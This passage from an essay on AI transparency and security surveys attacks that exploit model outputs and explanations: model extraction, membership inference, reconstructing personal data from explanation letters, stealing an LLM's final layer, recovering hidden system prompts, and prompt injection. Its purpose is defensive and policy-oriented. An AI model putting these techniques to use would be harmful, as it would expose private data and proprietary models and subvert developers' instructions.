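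The advice that reveals less is also simpler to follow, since the applicant has to change only one thing. The proof assumes that the lender always finds the exact nearest point, so rounding the figures would also help protect the formula.

This matters for credit agencies in Europe, because the CJEU allowed national courts to accept counterfactuals and the Wiesbaden court allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula secret. A carelessly chosen counterfactual could reveal a simple formula in a single letter. For most other explanations, though, the risk depends on how many someone can get. A person who uses her right to an explanation learns only about her own record and can't submit 1,001 invented applicants. People can pool their letters, as noyb's volunteers pooled their scores, but that takes far more effort than querying an online service.

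### Finding out who was in the training data

An explanation can also expose people who have nothing to do with the decision it explains. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, confirming that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

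In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested whether releasing gradients as explanations makes it easier for an attacker to tell if a record was in a model's training data. Training tends to move the model's decision boundary away from the training records. Gradients are usually small far from the boundary, so a small gradient suggests that the record was in the training data. Half of the records tested came from the training data, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

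The method clearly beat guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, but failed on census records, diabetic patients' records and images. The Texas model was right about 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, so it had largely memorised its data. The census model was right about 85% of both, which probably explains why the method failed on it. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by avoiding memorisation, which also improves the model's performance.

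Shokri and colleagues also found that attacks combining the explanation with the model's other outputs did no better than attacks using only the most revealing of them. A service that already publishes precise probabilities may therefore expose little more private information by adding gradients.

Explanations that show the customer the most influential training records pose a much greater privacy risk, because those records are real people's data. Researchers could recover almost all the records in some datasets this way. People from minorities were at particular risk, since unusual records tend to have more influence on a model.

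*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger attack and tests it on 15 explanation methods. With the methods' usual settings, the attack found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier research had. It worked on models trained on images, including images from two collections on which Shokri and colleagues' attack had failed. An explanation that passes a privacy test now may therefore fail a better one later. Adding noise, limiting extreme values and hiding parts of the explanations reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations only slightly less useful.

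Counterfactuals can also reveal whether a person's data was used to train a model. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes an experiment on a credit dataset in which an attack used the distance between a person and her counterfactual to infer whether she was in the training data. The attack identified about 5% of the people in the training data and wrongly named 1% of those outside it. With several other combinations of data and method, it did little better than chance.

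### Reading private data from an explanation letter

The person who receives an explanation can also lose privacy if someone else sees it. Suppose the lender compares the refused woman with the average approved applicant, who earns 45,000 euros and has 4 debts. Its letter states only that her income contributed −15 and her debts −4. Anyone who knows the formula and the baseline can work backwards:

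−15 = 1 × (income − 45), so her income is 30

−4 = −2 × (debts − 4), so she has 6 debts

Oksuz and colleagues describe a more general version of this attack, which researchers demonstrated on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attackers submitted their own data to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then used another person's explanation to estimate that person's data, whether or not it was in the training set.

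The remedy is to treat the letter as confidential personal data, limiting who can read it and how long the lender keeps it. The privacy risk doesn't justify refusing her the letter, because she already knows what she earns.

Other defences work only against particular attacks. Differential privacy adds a calculated amount of randomness during training so that no single record affects the model much. This protects the people in the training data, but it doesn't protect the woman's letter or stop a rival from copying the model. Limiting the number of queries helps against slow copying, but not if one counterfactual is enough. In one study in the review, slightly distorting the explanations changed the accuracy of the copies by less than one percentage point.

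Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. They also warn that many studies changed the attack method when they added explanations, so the explanations may be only partly responsible for the attacks' success. Most of the evidence comes from tabular and image data, and little of it covers explanations of language models.

### Recovering part of a language model

Large language models are far harder to copy, but their interfaces can also reveal parts of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars.

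The leak came from two options for programmers. One showed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and the other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. A language model may score 100,000 possible tokens, but its final layer calculates all the scores from a much smaller set of internal numbers. With enough answers from the model, the researchers could work out how many internal numbers there were and how the layer converted them into scores.

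Carlini and colleagues also found the number of internal values in two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost 200 dollars for the first and 800 for the second. OpenAI confirmed both numbers and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that recovering the final layer would cost about 2,000 dollars for the first model and 8,000 for the second, but did not try. The rest of each model remained secret, and they saw no obvious way to get beyond the final layer and no immediate practical use for that layer.

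Before publishing, the researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI gave permission for the tests on its models, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Restricting these options disadvantages customers, who use them, for instance, to control the form of a model's answers. Another group had discovered the flaw independently, so staying silent would not have kept it secret.

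The changes did not spread to the whole industry. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) noted that some services had removed the option to adjust tokens, while others still offered it. The paper used token probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts and made some progress in recovering chatbots' confidential system prompts, so companies shouldn't count on those prompts staying hidden.

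*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes hiding the size of the internal layer by slightly altering the model's outputs. The method computes these alterations from the model's internal numbers and a private hash, which scrambles those numbers in a secret way. Repeating a question therefore shouldn't help attackers average out the alterations, as it would if they changed with every answer.

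It is hard to know how well such defences work in commercial use. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as services and found that researchers tested defences on live services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

### The case against relying on secrecy

Computer security researchers have argued about openness for much longer than AI researchers have. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) examines what AI developers could learn from security researchers. Security by obscurity means protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works. Most security experts now consider this inadequate.

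The objection dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to be secret. An army can quickly replace a stolen key, but if its security depends on a secret design, one deserter can expose all its messages. The private hash in the 2026 proposal follows this principle, since its inventors could publish the method without weakening it.

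Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a good design can make an attack harder, but they object that companies come to rely on secrecy and that it keeps out people who would have found the mistakes. When the US standards institute NIST chooses a new encryption method, it publishes the candidates and invites everyone to try to break them. Researchers broke a leading candidate called SIKE, which was much better than discovering the flaw after banks had adopted it.

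But openness doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Hall and colleagues cite security expert Bruce Schneier's point that publishing code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws that are found. Similarly, the city agency responsible for checking New York's hiring audits missed most of the potential violations.

Someone who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it immediately alerts everyone, including attackers, while telling only the developer lets the developer ignore it. Many researchers, including Carlini and colleagues, therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Companies used to threaten such researchers with lawsuits, and some still do, but many now pay them for reporting flaws.

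According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage the research needed to find flaws, and some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings. These restrictions are a poor use of secrecy because criminals don't follow terms of service.

### Where AI differs from other software

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the developer can repair the flaw before the researcher publishes it. A programmer can often do this by correcting a few lines of code, but some flaws in language models cannot be fixed this way. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Zhou and colleagues explain that the company's instructions, the customer's question and the web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in current models enforces the difference between them.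 Further training can make the model more resistant, but a published attack might still work months later with different wording.

It can also be unclear whom to notify. If a model has memorised private emails, the developer, the owner of the email archive and the people who wrote the emails all have a stake, and their interests may conflict. The writers would want to know, but strangers would also learn from a public announcement where to look for the emails.

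Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. Two of the factors they consider are whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the information anyway. Both factors favoured publication in Carlini and colleagues' case, but they would weigh against publishing a detailed account of how a model had helped a tester design a dangerous virus. Hospitals can't stop a virus by installing a patch, and few attackers might have worked out the method alone.

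If OpenAI discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs itself, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do neither, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Some companies explain a complex model by publishing a simplified version of it, which can also be impossible to take back. Oksuz and colleagues report that such versions can leak more about the training data than the original model does.

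Hall and colleagues compare the fear of misuse with old arguments about encrypted messaging. Criminals use encryption, but security researchers have defended it because it also protects journalists and dissidents. The comparison works for many uses of AI but is less convincing for the most dangerous ones, because AI could help someone plan an attack, while an encrypted app can only hide the plan. Hall and colleagues accept that the answer depends on context.

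These differences justify more caution about disclosing model weights and attack methods than security researchers usually apply to software. They have little bearing on whether the public should know who approved a model's release.

### Comparing disclosures by risk

Because the word "transparency" covers all of these disclosures, a developer can cite the danger of one as a reason to withhold another. It helps to compare what an attacker gains from each disclosure with what a forum, such as a court or regulator, gains from it.

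| Disclosure | What an attacker gets | What a forum gets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients for any input | A much faster way to copy many models, and sometimes clues about who was in the training data | A way to test which inputs matter, but nothing about who chose them |
| Counterfactuals | A point on or near the model's dividing line, and sometimes a simple model's whole formula | A statement about one decision that it can check against the model |
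| Weights | The model itself, permanently, with safeguards that can be removed | The chance to have independent experts test the model, but no record of how the developer made its decisions |
| Test results | A rough idea of the model's weaknesses, or a working attack if they include the successful prompts | Evidence of what the developer knew when it released the model |
| Incident reports | Sometimes a flaw that nobody has fixed yet | Evidence of the harm, its cause and how quickly the developer reacted |
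| Names of responsible staff | People to deceive, bribe or harass | Someone to question |

Disclosing gradients and weights creates the greatest technical risks, and it contributes little to accountability unless experts examine them. Test results, incident reports and names are much more useful for holding a developer to account, and most of what they contain would not help an attacker. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold some details from the public, but a weak reason to refuse all accountability disclosure.

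A developer can publish test results without publishing the details that would help an attacker. Suppose a developer sends its model 500 requests for help with breaking into computers, and the model complies with 15. The developer can publish the 3% rate, the date, who ran the tests and who decided that 3% was acceptable. An attacker learns only that some requests succeed, which he would have expected. He could copy the wording of the 15 successful requests, so the developer can share that in confidence with a regulator or an outside tester.

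If the model had complied with 300 of the 500 requests, the developer should postpone the release. Publishing the rate might attract attackers to the model, but hiding it would remove much of the pressure to postpone.

The main precaution for incident reports is to delay publishing the technical details. If a bank's chatbot shows customers other people's balances, the bank should immediately tell the regulator how it happened and warn the customers affected. It can publish the details after the repair. The delay needs a deadline, or else a developer could keep an embarrassing incident secret for years by leaving the flaw in place. If the bank can't repair the chatbot by then, it can switch off the chatbot's access to accounts and publish the details anyway.

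Publishing the names of engineers who can reach the weights can put them at risk, because an attacker could send them forged emails or threaten their families. A forum usually has little need for a public list of these engineers. It needs to know who approved the release, and at a large company that is normally a senior executive whose name is already public. The developer can give the engineers' names to the regulator.

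Some facts are harmless separately but useful in combination, which is one of Google's reasons for withholding figures on computing power. The worry is legitimate, but secrecy may protect less than a developer hopes. In 2024, researchers inferred figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI had not published.

Secrecy can reduce security for customers. A company that buys access to a language model through a reseller usually can't tell whether it is getting the model it paid for or a cheaper one. Zhou and colleagues found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could use against a dishonest provider without that provider's cooperation. Only 13.3% of the studies they reviewed were mainly about accountability, the availability and cost of a service, or whether the provider delivers what it promised. Researchers have focused much more on making models behave as intended.

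A developer that withholds information for security reasons should have to identify the sensitive part, explain what an attacker could do with it, and show it to someone independent. California's rules on redaction already require a version of the first two steps where security permits. This standard would easily justify withholding the 15 successful prompts, but not the date of the tests or the name of the executive who accepted the results.
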